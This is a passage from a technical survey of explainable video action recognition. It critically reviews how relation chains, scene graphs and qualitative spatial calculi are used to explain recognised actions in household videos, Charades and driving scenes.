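| Chains in the clip | $x$ | $s$ | $s'$ | $x^{\text{new}}$ | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (0.12, 0.88) | (0.12, 0) | 0.12 |
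| Second only | (0, 1) | (2, 0) | (0.88, 0.12) | (0, 0.12) | 0.12 |
| Both | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) | 1.00 |

If the final layers output "parking" when the total weight is above 0.5, they output it only when both chains occur. When only one chain occurs, most of the saliency goes to the missing chain and disappears in the last step.

The explanation consists of the $k$ most salient chains in the clip. In the example, the decision depends on both chains, because deleting either would lower the total weight from 1.00 to 0.12 and change the answer. Each chain has a saliency of 0.50 when both are present, but this does not mean that each accounts for half of the decision.

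A more basic limitation is that saliency doesn't depend on the predicted action. Hua and colleagues write it as a function of the chain, the clip and the predicted action, but the formulas above don't include the action, and the system computes saliency before it predicts one. If someone retrained only the final layers so that the same clip came out as "place" instead of "pick", the explanation would be the same list of chains. Like the in-degrees in ObjectGraphs, saliency also has no sign, so a highly ranked chain could count against the predicted action. The scores therefore indicate which chains the system passes on most strongly, but not how it uses them to predict the action.

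### Testing the ranked chains

Hua and colleagues compared their system with two simpler methods adapted from the work of Dubba and colleagues. Both score a chain $c$ for an action $a$ by how much more often it occurs in clips of that action than in other clips:

$$S(c, a) = \frac{|P(c,a)|}{|P(a)|} - \eta\,\frac{|N(c,a)|}{|N(a)|}.$$

$P(a)$ is the set of training clips that show the action, and $N(a)$ is the set of clips that don't. $P(c,a)$ and $N(c,a)$ are the clips in each set that contain the chain, and $\eta$ is an adjustable weight. The threshold method reports every action that has a high-scoring chain in the clip. The maximum method reports only the action with the highest-scoring chain.

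All the results come from four rounds of testing, each on a person who did not appear in the training videos. The "correct chain" columns give the share of recognised clips in which at least one of the top one, two or five chains matched a correct explanation.

| Method | Accuracy, relabelled clips | Correct chain in top 1 | Top 2 | Top 5 | Accuracy, original CAD-120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 53.9% | 53.6% | 57.6% | 67.2% | 67.3% |
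| Maximum | 54.3% | 29.8% | 33.8% | 35.4% | 71.0% |
| Hua and colleagues | 69.5% | 61.6% | 73.8% | 84.1% | 95.9% |

The gain in accuracy is large, but neither baseline combines evidence from several chains or uses a neural network. The same network without the saliency step would be a better comparison, because its final layers could learn combinations of chains without $M$. Hua and colleagues instead argue that saliency plays a key role because accuracy and the top-1 rate rose together during training. This is weak evidence, since two measures of a network often improve together as it trains.

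They also didn't compare their result on the original videos with the one from Tayyub, Tavanai and colleagues (2014), who had combined qualitative relations with numerical measurements on CAD-120 and reported a clear improvement over earlier methods. The 69.5% can't be compared with the 80% recall that Zhuo and colleagues report either, because Zhuo and colleagues' system could give several answers per clip.

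The test of the explanations is lenient. An explanation with one relevant chain and four irrelevant ones counts as a success in the top-5 column. The correct chains are also defined for each action, not each clip. For "pick", they include a hand going from disconnected to overlapping with any of the ten objects it could pick up. If someone's hand passes over a bowl on the way to picking up a cup, the chain for the bowl seems to count as correct. A short clip may also contain only a few chains, in which case five random choices would often include a correct one. Hua and colleagues don't report a random baseline.

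The test compares the ranking with reasons that people wrote down, so it measures plausibility. In 38.4% of recognised clips, the top chain wasn't among those reasons. The ranking may have been poor, or the system may have relied on something that people didn't consider a reason. In the second case, a chain that matched people's reasons would have been the less faithful explanation.

Deleting chains would help distinguish these cases, and it would be easy because the input is a list of ones and zeros. Someone could change the top chain's 1 to 0, rerun the system and see whether the predicted action changes, then do the same with a random chain. Hua and colleagues didn't try this. In one clip, the system missed the correct action and ranked two interactions between a hand and a microwave highest. Hua and colleagues say these interactions caused the error, but they didn't remove them to check.

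The system may also rely more on which objects interact than on how their relations change. In the relabelled clips, "clean" is the only action defined by a microwave and a cloth. The top chain in one correctly labelled clip was microwave–cloth–po–ppi, meaning that the cloth went from overlapping the microwave to being inside it. That explanation is correct, but the system might have answered "clean" for any chain with those two objects. The original activities also involve different objects, such as a bowl for cereal, so the 95.9% accuracy could depend mainly on the objects too. Shuffling the relations in each chain while keeping the object names would show how much the relations matter.

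Hua and colleagues also suggest using their system alongside more accurate action recognisers. They claim that when both give the same answer, the chains describe "the reasoning of the action recognition process". But agreement on a label doesn't show that the other recogniser reached it the same way, and for that recogniser the chains would be a post-hoc rationalisation.

### Actions outside the vocabulary

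Only seven of the ten actions in the relabelled dataset are explained by changes between objects. "Open" and "close" depend on the state of a single object, such as the door of a microwave, and "null" has no explanation. These three labels cover 249 of the 551 clips, or 45%. Zhuo and colleagues can explain opening and closing because their graphs include attributes. Hua and colleagues' system must choose among all ten labels but can justify its choice only with chains. When someone opens a microwave, it might list a hand overlapping the microwave. That chain could be true, and even useful for recognising the action, but the explanation would omit the opening itself, and a reader could not tell from the list that something was missing.

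For the other seven actions, Hua and colleagues had to translate the original definitions into RCC. "Not holding" became disconnected (dc) and "holding" became partly overlapping (po), so picking up a box is written hand–box–dc–po. The same chain describes a hand that touches the box, pushes it or passes in front of it. An explanation may therefore match the definition exactly even when nobody picked up the box.

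The definitions by Zhuo and colleagues are also narrow. Their system reports "drink" whenever a cup touches a head, even if the cup is empty. It reports "clean" when a cloth enters the microwave, so it would miss someone wiping a table and mislabel someone storing a cloth in the microwave. These definitions may work well on CAD-120, where the same few activities recur, but high accuracy there is not evidence that a cloth entering a microwave is what makes an action cleaning.

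*Neuro-Symbolic Manipulation Understanding with Enriched Semantic Event Chains* (Ziaeetabar, 2026) extends the vocabulary of relations used to describe actions performed by hand. For each pair of objects, its system records whether they are in contact, how they are positioned and how they are moving relative to each other, and it adds a new entry whenever any of these changes. It can therefore distinguish a hand that touches a cup from one that only overlaps it in the picture, provided that it detects contact correctly. Each relation also has a confidence score, which addresses the kind of error that led to so many false actions in the work of Zhuo and colleagues. To recognise an action, the system checks the record against conditions that must hold before and after the action, and the explanation lists the changes that supported the decision.

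Ziaeetabar reports competitive accuracy on videos of cooking and assembly, and better results than older symbolic methods and ordinary video networks when perception is poor. The explanations were also consistent over time, but that alone is weak evidence of faithfulness, since a system can produce the same wrong explanation in every frame. A stronger argument for faithfulness is that the decision step uses the recorded relations and not the pixels, as in the system by Zhuo and colleagues. However, the models that detect objects and contact remain opaque.

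*Trustworthy Visual Predicates for Robust Manipulation Understanding under Degradation* (2026) lists object states, spatial relations and changes over time among the things that relational and symbolic approaches to such actions record. An approach that records states could cover opening and closing.

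## Relation graphs for actions in the Charades videos

Written definitions were practical for the ten actions in the relabelled CAD-120 clips, but the Charades dataset has 157 actions, and people often perform several at once. Its 9,848 crowdsourced videos each last about 30 seconds and show 6.8 different actions on average. *Action Genome* (Ji, Krishna and colleagues, 2019) added scene graphs to these videos so that later systems could learn from examples how relationships change during an action.

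### Three groups of predicates

Annotators labelled five frames spread evenly over each action. They saw the name of the action and a short clip of the neighbouring frames, drew boxes around the person and the objects involved, and chose from 25 predicates to describe each relationship. They labelled 234,253 frames with 476,229 boxes and 1,715,568 relationships. Every relationship is between the person and an object, so a graph can record that someone is holding a box but not that the box is on a table.

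The predicates form three groups:

- *Attention* has three predicates: looking at, not looking at and unsure.
- *Spatial* has six: in front of, behind, on the side of, above, beneath and in.
- *Contact* has sixteen, including holding, touching, sitting on, drinking from and not contacting.

Predicates from all three groups can link the same person and object, so the graph is multi-relational. Ji and colleagues give the example of someone who starts beside a sofa, moves in front of it and sits down. The labels from the three groups might be as follows.

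| Group | Approaching the sofa | About to sit | Seated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | looking at | not looking at | not looking at |
| Spatial | on the side of | in front of | above |
| Contact | not contacting | not contacting | sitting on |

The change in contact completes the action, but the earlier change in position suggests that the person is about to sit. Standing up could produce the same labels in reverse, so a system needs the order of the labels to tell the two actions apart.

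Ji and colleagues suggest that the attention labels could help train explainable models. However, these labels record what the person in the video is looking at, which may differ from what a model uses to recognise the action.

### Predicted graphs and human-labelled graphs

To recognise actions, Ji and colleagues predict a scene graph for each frame and convert it into a table with a row for each of 35 object categories and a column for each predicate. The entry for object $i$ and predicate $j$ is

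$$C_{ij} = s_{o_i} \times s_{r_{ij}},$$

where $s_{o_i}$ is the generator's confidence that the object is present and $s_{r_{ij}}$ is its confidence in the predicate. If it is 90% confident in a sofa and 80% confident in "sitting on", the entry is 0.72. Each frame yields 875 such numbers. The system combines them with features from a video network, which processes the pixels of a short clip directly, and then predicts the actions.

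The system's mean average precision (mAP) was 44.3% with predicted graphs and 60.3% with human-labelled graphs, compared with 42.5% for the best earlier methods. When the system had only ten training examples of each new action, mAP was 42.7% with predicted graphs and 50.5% with human-labelled graphs, compared with 39.6% for an earlier method without graphs.

Ji and colleagues interpret the 16-point gap as the potential benefit of better scene graph generation. They add that 60.3% is not an upper limit, because only a few frames of each video have human labels. But the human-labelled graphs also contain hints about the answer, because annotators knew which action they were labelling and marked only the objects involved in it. If there were several cups on the table and the action was "drinking from a cup", they marked the one the person drank from. A generator that described every frame perfectly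 without knowing the action would not provide this hint.

Predicted predicates are also weaker evidence than they seem. Given the correct boxes and object names, the best generator included 49.4% of the labelled relationships in its top 20 guesses per frame, while a baseline that chose predicates by how often they accompany each object included 45.5%. This small difference suggests that the dataset's predicates are easy to guess from object names, although Ji and colleagues say that it avoids this bias, which is present in Visual Genome.

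### An object graph beside a relation graph

Ou, Mi and Chen (2022), in *Object-Relation Reasoning Graph for Action Recognition*, argue that earlier methods pool relationships across a video without modelling how each one changes. Their system, OR2G, builds two graphs from 16 frames.

In the object graph, each node combines an object's appearance with its name. Edges connect the person to every object in the same frame, and connect each object to itself in nearby frames. In the relation graph, the nodes are the relationships themselves. For a person and a chair, there is one node per frame, which combines the predicate with the relative position of the two boxes. An edge connects nodes $i$ and $j$ if they describe the same pair of objects at nearby times:

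$$A_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r_i = r_j \text{ and } t_i - t_j < 7, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $r_i$ is the pair of objects and $t_i$ is the frame number. If the person stands up, the nodes for person and chair change from "sitting on" to "not contacting", and sitting down reverses the change.

To join the graphs, OR2G treats each node of the relation graph as an edge of the object graph. A person who is sitting on a chair and holding a pillow has two such edges. The simplest way to update the person's node would be to average them:

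$$x'_p = f\Big(\frac{1}{d_p}\sum_{k} e_{pk}\Big),$$

where $e_{pk}$ is the vector for the relationship with object $k$, $d_p$ is the number of relationships and $f$ is a learned function. This would give the chair and the pillow equal weight whatever the action. OR2G therefore applies attention to the relationship vectors before averaging, which allows some to contribute more than others. The classifier receives the outputs of both graphs and of the module that joins them.

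Ou and colleagues tested the parts separately. The table gives mAP on Charades.

| Input to the classifier | Predicted graphs | Human-labelled graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Object graph, appearance only | 25.51% | 34.56% |
| Object graph, names only | 32.36% | 58.78% |
| Object graph, both | 32.65% | 59.77% |
| Both graphs, relation graph with positions only | 32.89% | 60.28% |
| Both graphs, relation graph with predicates only | 33.17% | 62.65% |
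| Both graphs, relation graph with both | 33.60% | 62.81% |
| Both graphs, joined | 34.24% | 63.28% |
| Joined graphs plus whole-video features | 44.91% | 67.51% |

The relation graph adds 3.0 percentage points with human labels and 1.0 with predicted ones. Joining the graphs adds about half a point in each case. Replacing predicted graphs with human-labelled ones has a much larger effect, raising mAP by 26 points with only the object graph and names, and by 29 points with both graphs joined. Most of the benefit of human labels therefore seems to come from knowing which objects are involved and when they appear, not from the relationships. This makes sense because many Charades actions include the object in their name, such as "holding a pillow".

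An average over 157 actions may hide larger gains on actions that involve the same objects. Separate scores for standing up and sitting down would test the relation graph better.

Ou and colleagues say that modelling these changes makes the network's reasoning more human-like and easier to explain. Their evidence is a few examples of correct labels. In one video, the object graph alone missed "someone is dressing", and adding the relation graph corrected this. The example shows that the relation graph can help recognition, but not which relationship led to the answer. OR2G has no step that picks out changes to show a user.

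### Selecting and naming the changes

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) add this step in *Language Model Guided Interpretable Video Action Reasoning*. They train two models together. The "language model" is a network that receives the names and predicates in the labelled scene graphs, not a general-purpose chatbot. The video model receives the visual features of each person–object pair and the layout of their boxes. After training, the system uses only the video model.

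The video model represents each pair of objects $k$ in each frame $t$ as a vector $x_{t,k}$. A selector then decides which frames to keep and which pairs to keep within them:

$$y_{t,k} = u_t\, u_{t,k}\, x_{t,k}.$$

Both $u_t$ and $u_{t,k}$ are 1 if the selector's score is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A transformer predicts the actions from the vectors that remain. To explain its prediction, the system compares each remaining vector with the language model's vectors for named relationships and uses the nearest name. In one CAD-120 clip, the system kept the person and a box in the second and tenth frames. The nearest names were "holding box" and "not holding box", and the system gave these as the evidence for the action "place".

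The language model guides the video model's training in three ways. The video model learns to produce visual vectors close to the vectors for the matching words, to select the same relationships as the language model, and to predict similar action probabilities. With human-drawn boxes, this guidance raised mAP on Charades from 61.1% to 63.6%. Most of the gain came from matching the vectors and the action probabilities, and adding the guidance on selection to these two raised mAP by only 0.2 points.

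With predicted boxes and no whole-video features, the system scored 35.3%, compared with 34.2% for OR2G. Wang and colleagues list the same ResNet-101 network for both, but Ou and colleagues report using the larger ResNet-152 for object features. When both systems also used a video network, their scores were almost equal, at 45.1% and 44.9%. On CAD-120, the system's average recall was 85%, compared with 80% for Zhuo and colleagues' system, which relies on written definitions.

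The experiment that comes closest to testing the explanations compared versions with and without selection, neither using the language model's guidance. On Charades, selection reduced the average number of relationships per video from 36.6 to 26.0, while mAP fell only from 61.4% to 61.1%. On CAD-120, the average fell from 49.8 to 14.2, and recall rose from 73% to 75%. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the selector finds the changes that matter.

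Information from the discarded relationships can still reach the classifier, because the system summarises all the relationships in the video and attaches the summary to every vector before selection. SIR largely avoids this problem by pruning first. Testing the selector properly would require deleting the discarded relationships before computing the summary.

A separate problem is that, as in ObjectGraphs, the classifier never receives the names. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the names are correct, and some of their examples are hard to accept as explanations. For "taking a blanket from somewhere", the evidence is a change from "holding blanket" to "not contacting blanket". That sounds like someone putting a blanket down, and nearly the same change was the evidence for "place" in the CAD-120 clip.

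In another video, the chain for someone working on a laptop is "in front of", then "looking at", then "not contacting". These predicates come from different groups and could all be true throughout, so the chain may not describe any change in the scene.

The explanations can still help find errors. In one clip, a person drank from a cup, so the relationship between head and cup went from "apart" to "contacting" and back. The selector discarded the frame with the contact, leaving "apart" in every remaining frame, and the system predicted "null".

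### Separating one action from the others

The selector makes one selection for the whole video, even if the video shows six or seven actions. In *Prompt-guided Disentangled Representation for Action Recognition* (2025), Wu, Zhu and colleagues instead let a user specify an action and try to separate the part of the scene graph that belongs to it. In one video with 15 labelled actions, their system, ProDA, separates the person's interaction with a shoe from those with a table, a chair, a cup, a book and food.

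The prompt is a list of ones and zeros, with a one for each specified action. ProDA turns it into several candidate vectors $q_1, \dots, q_T$ and adds a mixture of them to each node's features $f$:

$$f^{*} = f + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t q_t.$$

The weights $\alpha_t$ depend on the prompt and the node, so the same prompt can affect a shoe and a cup differently. A graph network then uses learned weights to control how much information passes along each edge. ProDA runs this process once for the specified actions and once for all the others, then combines the two results to label the whole video.

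With human-labelled graphs, ProDA reached 71.1% mAP, compared with 67.5% for OR2G with whole-video features. This result is hard to interpret because the prompts come from the correct labels. Some prompts contain only actions that occur in the video, while others contain 16 actions, including some that don't occur, to discourage the network from copying the prompt. Wu and colleagues don't specify which prompts produced the 71.1%.

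A safer figure is 59.0%, from a classifier that uses ProDA's features before the prompt enters. This is only one point higher than the same video encoder scored when trained without ProDA, and lower than the 63.3% that OR2G achieved with human-labelled graphs and no whole-video features.

Wu and colleagues also test the weights that ProDA gives each frame for the specified action, which are closer to an explanation. They check whether the frames with high weights match the times when annotators say the action occurs. When prompts included absent actions and a match required at least 50% overlap, the score was 43.7% if relevant frames needed a weight above 0.2 and 23.0% if they needed one above 0.7.

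ProDA was not trained on the timing of actions, so these matches are some evidence that its weights follow the action. But highlighting more frames improved the score, and the test has no baseline that highlights the whole video. Like Hua and colleagues' test of relation chains, it measures plausibility, not faithfulness.

### Pruning graphs by gaze

*G3EGO* (Haralović, Ramakrishnan and Talavera Martinez, 2026) uses the camera wearer's gaze, recorded by an eye tracker, to help decide which objects to keep in scene graphs of first-person videos. The method was not tested on Charades. Its main dataset, MECCANO, contains 20 videos of people assembling a toy motorbike, divided into 8,839 segments with 61 types of action.

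For each frame, a vision-language model writes a sentence about what the wearer is doing, such as "The camera wearer is opening a cabinet above a counter." A parser extracts the verbs, objects and relations, and a detector locates the objects. The resulting graphs often include parts and tools that happen to be on the table. Pruning keeps only these nodes:

$$\hat{V}_t = \{c,\ v_t,\ o^g_t\} \cup O^v_t,$$

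where $c$ is the camera wearer, $v_t$ is the main verb, $o^g_t$ is the object whose box centre is nearest the gaze, and $O^v_t$ is the set of objects directly connected to the verb.

On MECCANO, pruning reduced the average graph from 13.6 nodes to 3.8. On EGTEA Gaze+, a set of kitchen videos, the reduction was smaller, from 4.5 nodes to 3.8, because the sentences mentioned fewer objects. The table shows the effect on recognition in MECCANO with ten frames per segment. Macro-F1 gives rare and common actions equal weight.

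| Version | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full graph | 37.34% | 8.61% |
| Two random objects per frame | 21.22% | 7.95% |
| Pruned by gaze | 37.90% | 10.63% |
| Pruned by gaze, with gaze coordinates as extra input | 23.45% | 8.62% |

Gaze pruning barely changed accuracy but improved macro-F1 by two points, so it mainly helped with less common actions. The comparison with random pruning shows that having fewer objects doesn't by itself explain the benefit. The benefit still may not come from gaze, because random pruning can remove the object of the verb, which gaze pruning always keeps. A version that kept only the verb's objects and ignored gaze would separate the two effects.

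With 32 frames, hand positions and a stronger model of time, accuracy rose to 46.5% and macro-F1 to 21.3%. This was the highest macro-F1 that Haralović and colleagues found for MECCANO, although macro-F1 was not reported for the most accurate video models, which reached accuracies of up to 52.8%.

Haralović and colleagues call the pruned graphs interpretable, and they are easier to read. Unlike the attention labels in Action Genome, gaze also affects what the network receives. But pruning never removes the node for the main verb, which contains features of the whole frame, so an irrelevant tool can disappear from the graph and still influence the answer. This is a serious limitation because the model depends heavily on those features. Without them, accuracy fell from 46.5% to 27.0%, slightly below the 27.3% from always guessing the most common action.

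### Accuracy and the quality of explanations

Wang and colleagues argue that explanations built into a model are more trustworthy than those added afterwards, because they must be consistent with how the model makes its predictions. They also present better recognition as a sign that the model has found the right relationships. This argument has some merit, because a system that had to predict actions only from the relationships it displays would be less accurate if most of them were wrong or irrelevant.

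The argument that relationships explain the answer works only if the answer has to come from them, and in these systems much of it can come from elsewhere. Whole-video features raise OR2G's score from 34.2% to 44.9%, a much larger gain than the relation graph provides. The video network that supplies these features scored 37.5% by itself, higher than OR2G without them. Adding the network makes the system more accurate, but a list of relationships then explains less of the answer.

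An experiment with ProDA shows that accuracy can rise while a model's use of the video gets worse. Two parts of ProDA's training encourage the network to separate the specified actions from the others without losing information about the video, and both normally allow some tolerance. When Wu and colleagues kept both parts but removed the tolerance, final mAP was 68.4%, compared with 67.5% without either part. But the score from features before the prompt fell from 57.4% to 8.0%. They conclude that the network had learned to rely on the prompt instead of the video. The version with the higher final accuracy had almost stopped using the video, so any relationships it highlighted would have been a misleading explanation.

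Standing up and sitting down allow a more direct test of whether a system uses the changes it reports. Reversing the frames of a "sitting down" video puts "sitting on" before "not contacting" instead of after it. If the explanation reverses but the system still predicts "sitting down", the reported change was probably not the reason for its prediction.

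## Driving scenes with several kinds of relation on each edge

Like the graphs in Action Genome, a Qualitative Explainable Graph (QXG) has several kinds of relation on each edge, but a program derives them from the positions and sizes of the objects' boxes instead of an annotator labelling them. *Acquiring Qualitative Explainable Graphs for Automated Driving Scene Interpretation* (Belmecheri, Gotlieb and colleagues, 2023) introduced QXGs for traffic scenes, using one kind of relation. The same researchers later combined four kinds to explain why a car stopped, accelerated or turned.

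They build their graphs from nuScenes, a public collection of 20-second driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, with two frames per second. The recording car, known as the ego car, carried cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. For 850 scenes, the dataset provides the objects' boxes and identities, so most of the experiments don't include detection or tracking errors. The explanations use a view from above, which avoids the false overlaps that a flat picture can add to the relation chains of Hua and colleagues.

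### The four calculi

A qualitative calculus replaces numerical measurements with a fixed set of named relations. *Towards Trustworthy Automated Driving through Qualitative Scene Understanding and Explanations* (Belmecheri, Gotlieb and colleagues, 2024) uses separate calculi for distance, relative position, motion and direction.

The *Qualitative Distance Calculus* has four relations: very close, close, far and very far. A program chooses between them by comparing the distance between the centres of two objects' bounding boxes with fixed thresholds. It can therefore rate a pedestrian touching the back of a long bus as further from the bus than from a small car two metres away.

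*Rectangle algebra* describes how two boxes lie relative to each other. Each box covers an interval on the x-axis and another on the y-axis, and two intervals can be related in 13 ways. The table gives the conditions for each relation between an interval from $a_1$ to $a_2$ and another from $b_1$ to $b_2$.

| Relation of first to second | Condition | Inverse |
|---|---|---|
| before | $a_2 < b_1$ | after |
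| meets | $a_2 = b_1$ | met by |
| overlaps | $a_1 < b_1 < a_2 < b_2$ | overlapped by |
| starts | $a_1 = b_1$ and $a_2 < b_2$ | started by |
| during | $b_1 < a_1$ and $a_2 < b_2$ | contains |
| finishes | $b_1 < a_1$ and $a_2 = b_2$ | finished by |
| equals | $a_1 = b_1$ and $a_2 = b_2$ | equals |

One relation for each axis gives 13 × 13 = 169 combinations. Most should be rare in practice, because seven of the 13 relations need two coordinates to be exactly equal, which seldom happens with measured positions unless someone rounds them. The other six relations give 36 combinations. Even these are more detailed than the Region Connection Calculus, which records that two boxes are disconnected but not which side each is on.

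The *Qualitative Trajectory Calculus* describes motion. In its basic form, each object is moving towards the other (−), away from it (+) or neither (0). For object $a$ relative to object $b$, this is the sign of

$$d(a_{t+1}, b_t) - d(a_t, b_t),$$

where $d$ is distance and $t$ is the frame. Two objects with three possible signs each give nine relations. This is the only one of the four calculi that needs two frames.

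The *Star Calculus* divides the space around an object into sectors and records which sector the other object is in. The QXG papers use four quarters, such as north-east and north-west, and call this version STAR4. Hua and colleagues use the same name for a version with 16 sectors.

### A pedestrian near a stopped car

Distance labels show that an object is approaching only when it crosses a threshold. Suppose a car is standing still, and "close" means between 5 and 15 metres from its centre. A pedestrian eight metres ahead of the car's centre walks from six metres right of the centre line to four metres right of it, so the distance falls from 10.0 to 8.9 metres. The label is "close" in every frame, and it would be the same if the pedestrian walked back the same way.

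The table adds the other calculi and a third case in which the pedestrian approaches from behind the car. Within each case, the labels are the same in every frame.

| Calculus | Approaching, ahead | Leaving, ahead | Approaching, behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | close | close | close |
| Trajectory (pedestrian) | − | + | − |
| Star | north-east | north-east | south-east |
| Rectangle (car to pedestrian) | before, before | before, before | before, after |

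The first two cases differ in trajectory, but a pedestrian ahead of the car and one behind it have the same trajectory label. Those two differ in direction, so distance, trajectory and direction together give all three cases different descriptions.

In these cases, rectangle algebra adds nothing to the star calculus. It becomes useful if the approaching pedestrian keeps walking until they are half a metre right of the centre line. The star label is still "north-east", but the first rectangle relation changes from "before" to "contains" because the pedestrian is now within the car's width and so in its path.

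Adding calculi makes the geometric description more precise but does not supply the traffic rules. A runner and someone strolling could still receive the same labels, as could a pedestrian at a crossing and one stepping out between parked cars.

### Evidence that several kinds work better than one

The most direct comparison predates QXGs. *Benchmarking Qualitative Spatial Calculi for Video Activity Analysis* (Sridhar, Cohn and Hogg, 2011) tested combinations of five kinds of relation: overlap (a version of the Region Connection Calculus), direction, relative speed, relative size and trajectory. It used 36 outdoor videos of 150 to 200 frames, each showing one or more of six actions: approach, bounce, catch, jump, kick and lift.

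Their graphs have three layers. The first contains the objects, the second contains the periods when two objects keep the same relation, and the third records how those periods relate in time, using the same 13 interval relations as the table above. For example, a bouncing ball alternates between two directions relative to the person, while throwing changes both overlap and trajectory.

Sridhar and colleagues compared the combinations on three tasks:

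- *Classification*: name the action in a segment of video, after training on the other videos.
- *Clustering*: group segments without using their labels. The score is the Rand index, which measures how often the groups and the true labels agree on whether two segments belong together.
- *Detection*: find when an action happens in a video. A detection counts if it overlaps the labelled period by more than 50%.

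All five kinds together gave the highest accuracy on every task. The main remaining confusion was between "approach" and "catch". The results support combining relations for recognition, but the evidence is limited. Sridhar and colleagues present the accuracies only in a chart of the best combinations, without a measure of uncertainty, and a difference of one or two videos out of 36 could change the order. They also did not measure whether the additional relations made the results easier to explain.

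A second comparison uses CAD-120, the set of household activities. Tayyub, Tavanai and colleagues (2015), in *Qualitative and Quantitative Spatio-Temporal Relations in Daily Living Activity Recognition*, first presented in 2014, combined three sets of features:

- *Qualitative spatial features* count sequences of up to four overlap relations, such as apart, overlapping, apart. With three possible relations, there are 120 such sequences for each pair of objects or body parts.
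- *Qualitative temporal features* record whether each relation lasted for a shorter, similar or longer time than the one before it.
- *Quantitative spatial features* include measured distances between objects and parts of the body.

Each set is meant to cover a weakness of the others. Talking on the phone and biting an apple can involve the same changes in overlap, but with different timing. Distinguishing similar activities at different scales or speeds may require measurements. A selection step keeps the most informative features that don't duplicate one another, and a standard classifier predicts the activity. According to Hua and colleagues, all three sets together gave the best recognition. They added time and measured distances to one calculus, so the result doesn't show whether several qualitative calculi work better than one.

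Tayyub and colleagues also get more information from a single calculus. When someone stacks or unstacks three objects, two of the three pairs go through the same chain of relations in both activities. The researchers therefore add an entry for every pair whenever any pair's relation changes, which preserves the order of changes across pairs. In their example, 6 of 15 entries then differ between stacking and unstacking, compared with 1 of 5 when each pair has its own chain.

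One calculus may be enough when motion distinguishes the activities. *Pair-Activity Analysis from Video Using Qualitative Trajectory Calculus* classifies and clusters the activities of two interacting objects or people from their relative motion.

None of the QXG papers from 2023 to 2025 discussed in this section measures the effect of removing one calculus at a time. The longer 2024 paper claims that its analysis and experiments show the combination of four to be "appropriate and sufficient", but all its explanation experiments use all four. A 2025 version leaves out the star calculus without testing the effect. The case for using these four calculi on traffic therefore rests on examples like the pedestrian above and on experiments with other relations in other settings.

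### Building the graph

The 2023 version of the QXG uses only rectangle algebra. For each frame, the builder finds the relation between every pair of objects present. It starts with all 169 relations as candidates, tests each one and deletes those that don't hold. The procedure comes from a method in which a person judges whether each relation holds. In a QXG, a program does this by checking the boxes, so the labels are computed from coordinates rather than learned.

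Belmecheri and colleagues work through a scene with an ego car and three other vehicles. The edge from the ego car to vehicle 3 has the label (before, after) in the second frame and (contains, after) in the third. Vehicle 3 has therefore moved within the ego car's extent on the x-axis but is still separate from it on the y-axis. Vehicle 3 is absent from the fourth frame, so its edges get no new labels, but the earlier labels stay in the graph.

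A graph of $m$ objects over $n$ frames takes space proportional to $n m^2$. The lidar graphs in the 2023 experiments average 76 objects, with edges between 85% of all pairs. They are far denser than the human-drawn graphs in Visual Genome, and a missing edge means only that two objects never appeared in the same frame.

Belmecheri and colleagues reduced 43.3 GB of camera and lidar data to 3 GB of graphs. Building a lidar graph took an average of 1.7 milliseconds per frame. But a graph's size grows with the square of the number of objects, and they estimate that a scene with more than 358 objects would produce a graph larger than its lidar data.

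Adding calculi increases the number of possible labels. If every combination were possible, 169 rectangle, 4 distance, 9 trajectory and 4 star relations would give 24,336 labels for one pair of objects in one frame. Many combinations cannot occur, since two ordinary cars can't overlap and be very far apart, but a classifier still has to learn many rare ones from few examples.

Some of the information is redundant. If the ego car is "before" a pedestrian on both axes, the star label must be "north-east". A change from "far" to "close" also implies that at least one object has moved towards the other. This redundancy can help catch errors, because contradictory labels can't all be correct. The longer 2024 paper mentions such consistency checks as a benefit of qualitative reasoning but leaves their use against perception errors for future work.

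The explanations also get longer. Four labels per frame over five frames make 20 labels for a single pair, and a passenger who asks why the car stopped probably needs only one or two. A short ranked list may help more, as it did with Das and Chernova's robot.

The effect on speed is unclear. The longer 2024 paper reports less than one second for most frames with four calculi, and says the method works in real time for scenes with no more than 50 to 100 objects. But the shorter *Trustworthy Automated Driving through Qualitative Scene Understanding and Explanations* (Belmecheri, Gotlieb and colleagues, 2024) reports less than 50 milliseconds for a frame with 160 objects, also with four calculi.

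### Scoring object pairs against an action

A typical lidar graph has more than 2,000 edges, so the system has to select which to show. It starts from an action that has already happened, such as a stop, and takes the relation chain of each pair of objects over the last five frames. A classifier for that action then scores each chain. In the longer 2024 paper's example, object 1 stops. Its chain with object 2 scores 0.8 and its chain with object 3 scores 0.2, so the system gives object 2 as the reason.

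The paper calls these explanations "post-hoc rationalizations", which is accurate because the system observes the cars from outside and has no access to how the driver or driving software decided.

To train the classifiers, Belmecheri and colleagues needed labels for the ego car's actions, which nuScenes doesn't provide. They assigned these labels using rules based on the car's speed, acceleration and rate of turning. "Stop", for example, means that speed and acceleration are both below small thresholds. The other actions are accelerating, cruising, steering left and steering right.

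As printed, the rule for accelerating requires only that the size of the acceleration is above zero, which is also true of a braking car. The rule for steering left requires the size of a vector to be below a negative number, which is impossible. These may be notation errors, but the labels do seem to contain far more right turns than left turns. In the experiments with all five actions, every classifier had a precision above 40% for steering right but none had more than 1% for steering left, which is hard to explain otherwise.

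A larger problem is that every chain in a scene gets the same label. If the ego car stops for a pedestrian, the training data also marks a parked car behind it as an example of "stop". The labels don't show which object mattered, so the classifier can only learn which relations commonly accompany stopping.

The car's own motion is also part of the evidence. Each five-frame chain takes its label from the action in its fifth frame, and the trajectory relations record whether the ego car is moving towards or away from the other object. A classifier could therefore recognise a stop partly from the car having stopped, whatever the other object is doing.

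### Perfect precision and low recall

The longer 2024 paper tests two types of classifier on scenes not used for training. A *one-class* classifier learns what chains look like during one action and rejects any that look unusual. A *multi-class* classifier chooses among all five actions. The table compares the one-class method the researchers recommend with a multi-class random forest.

| Action | One-class isolation forest: recall | Precision | Multi-class random forest: recall | Precision |
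|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising | 88.8% | 100% | 24.7% | 1.6% |
| Accelerating | 90.3% | 100% | 22.0% | 50.5% |
| Stopping | 87.7% | 100% | 39.3% | 27.1% |
| Steering right | 92.0% | 100% | 26.8% | 43.8% |
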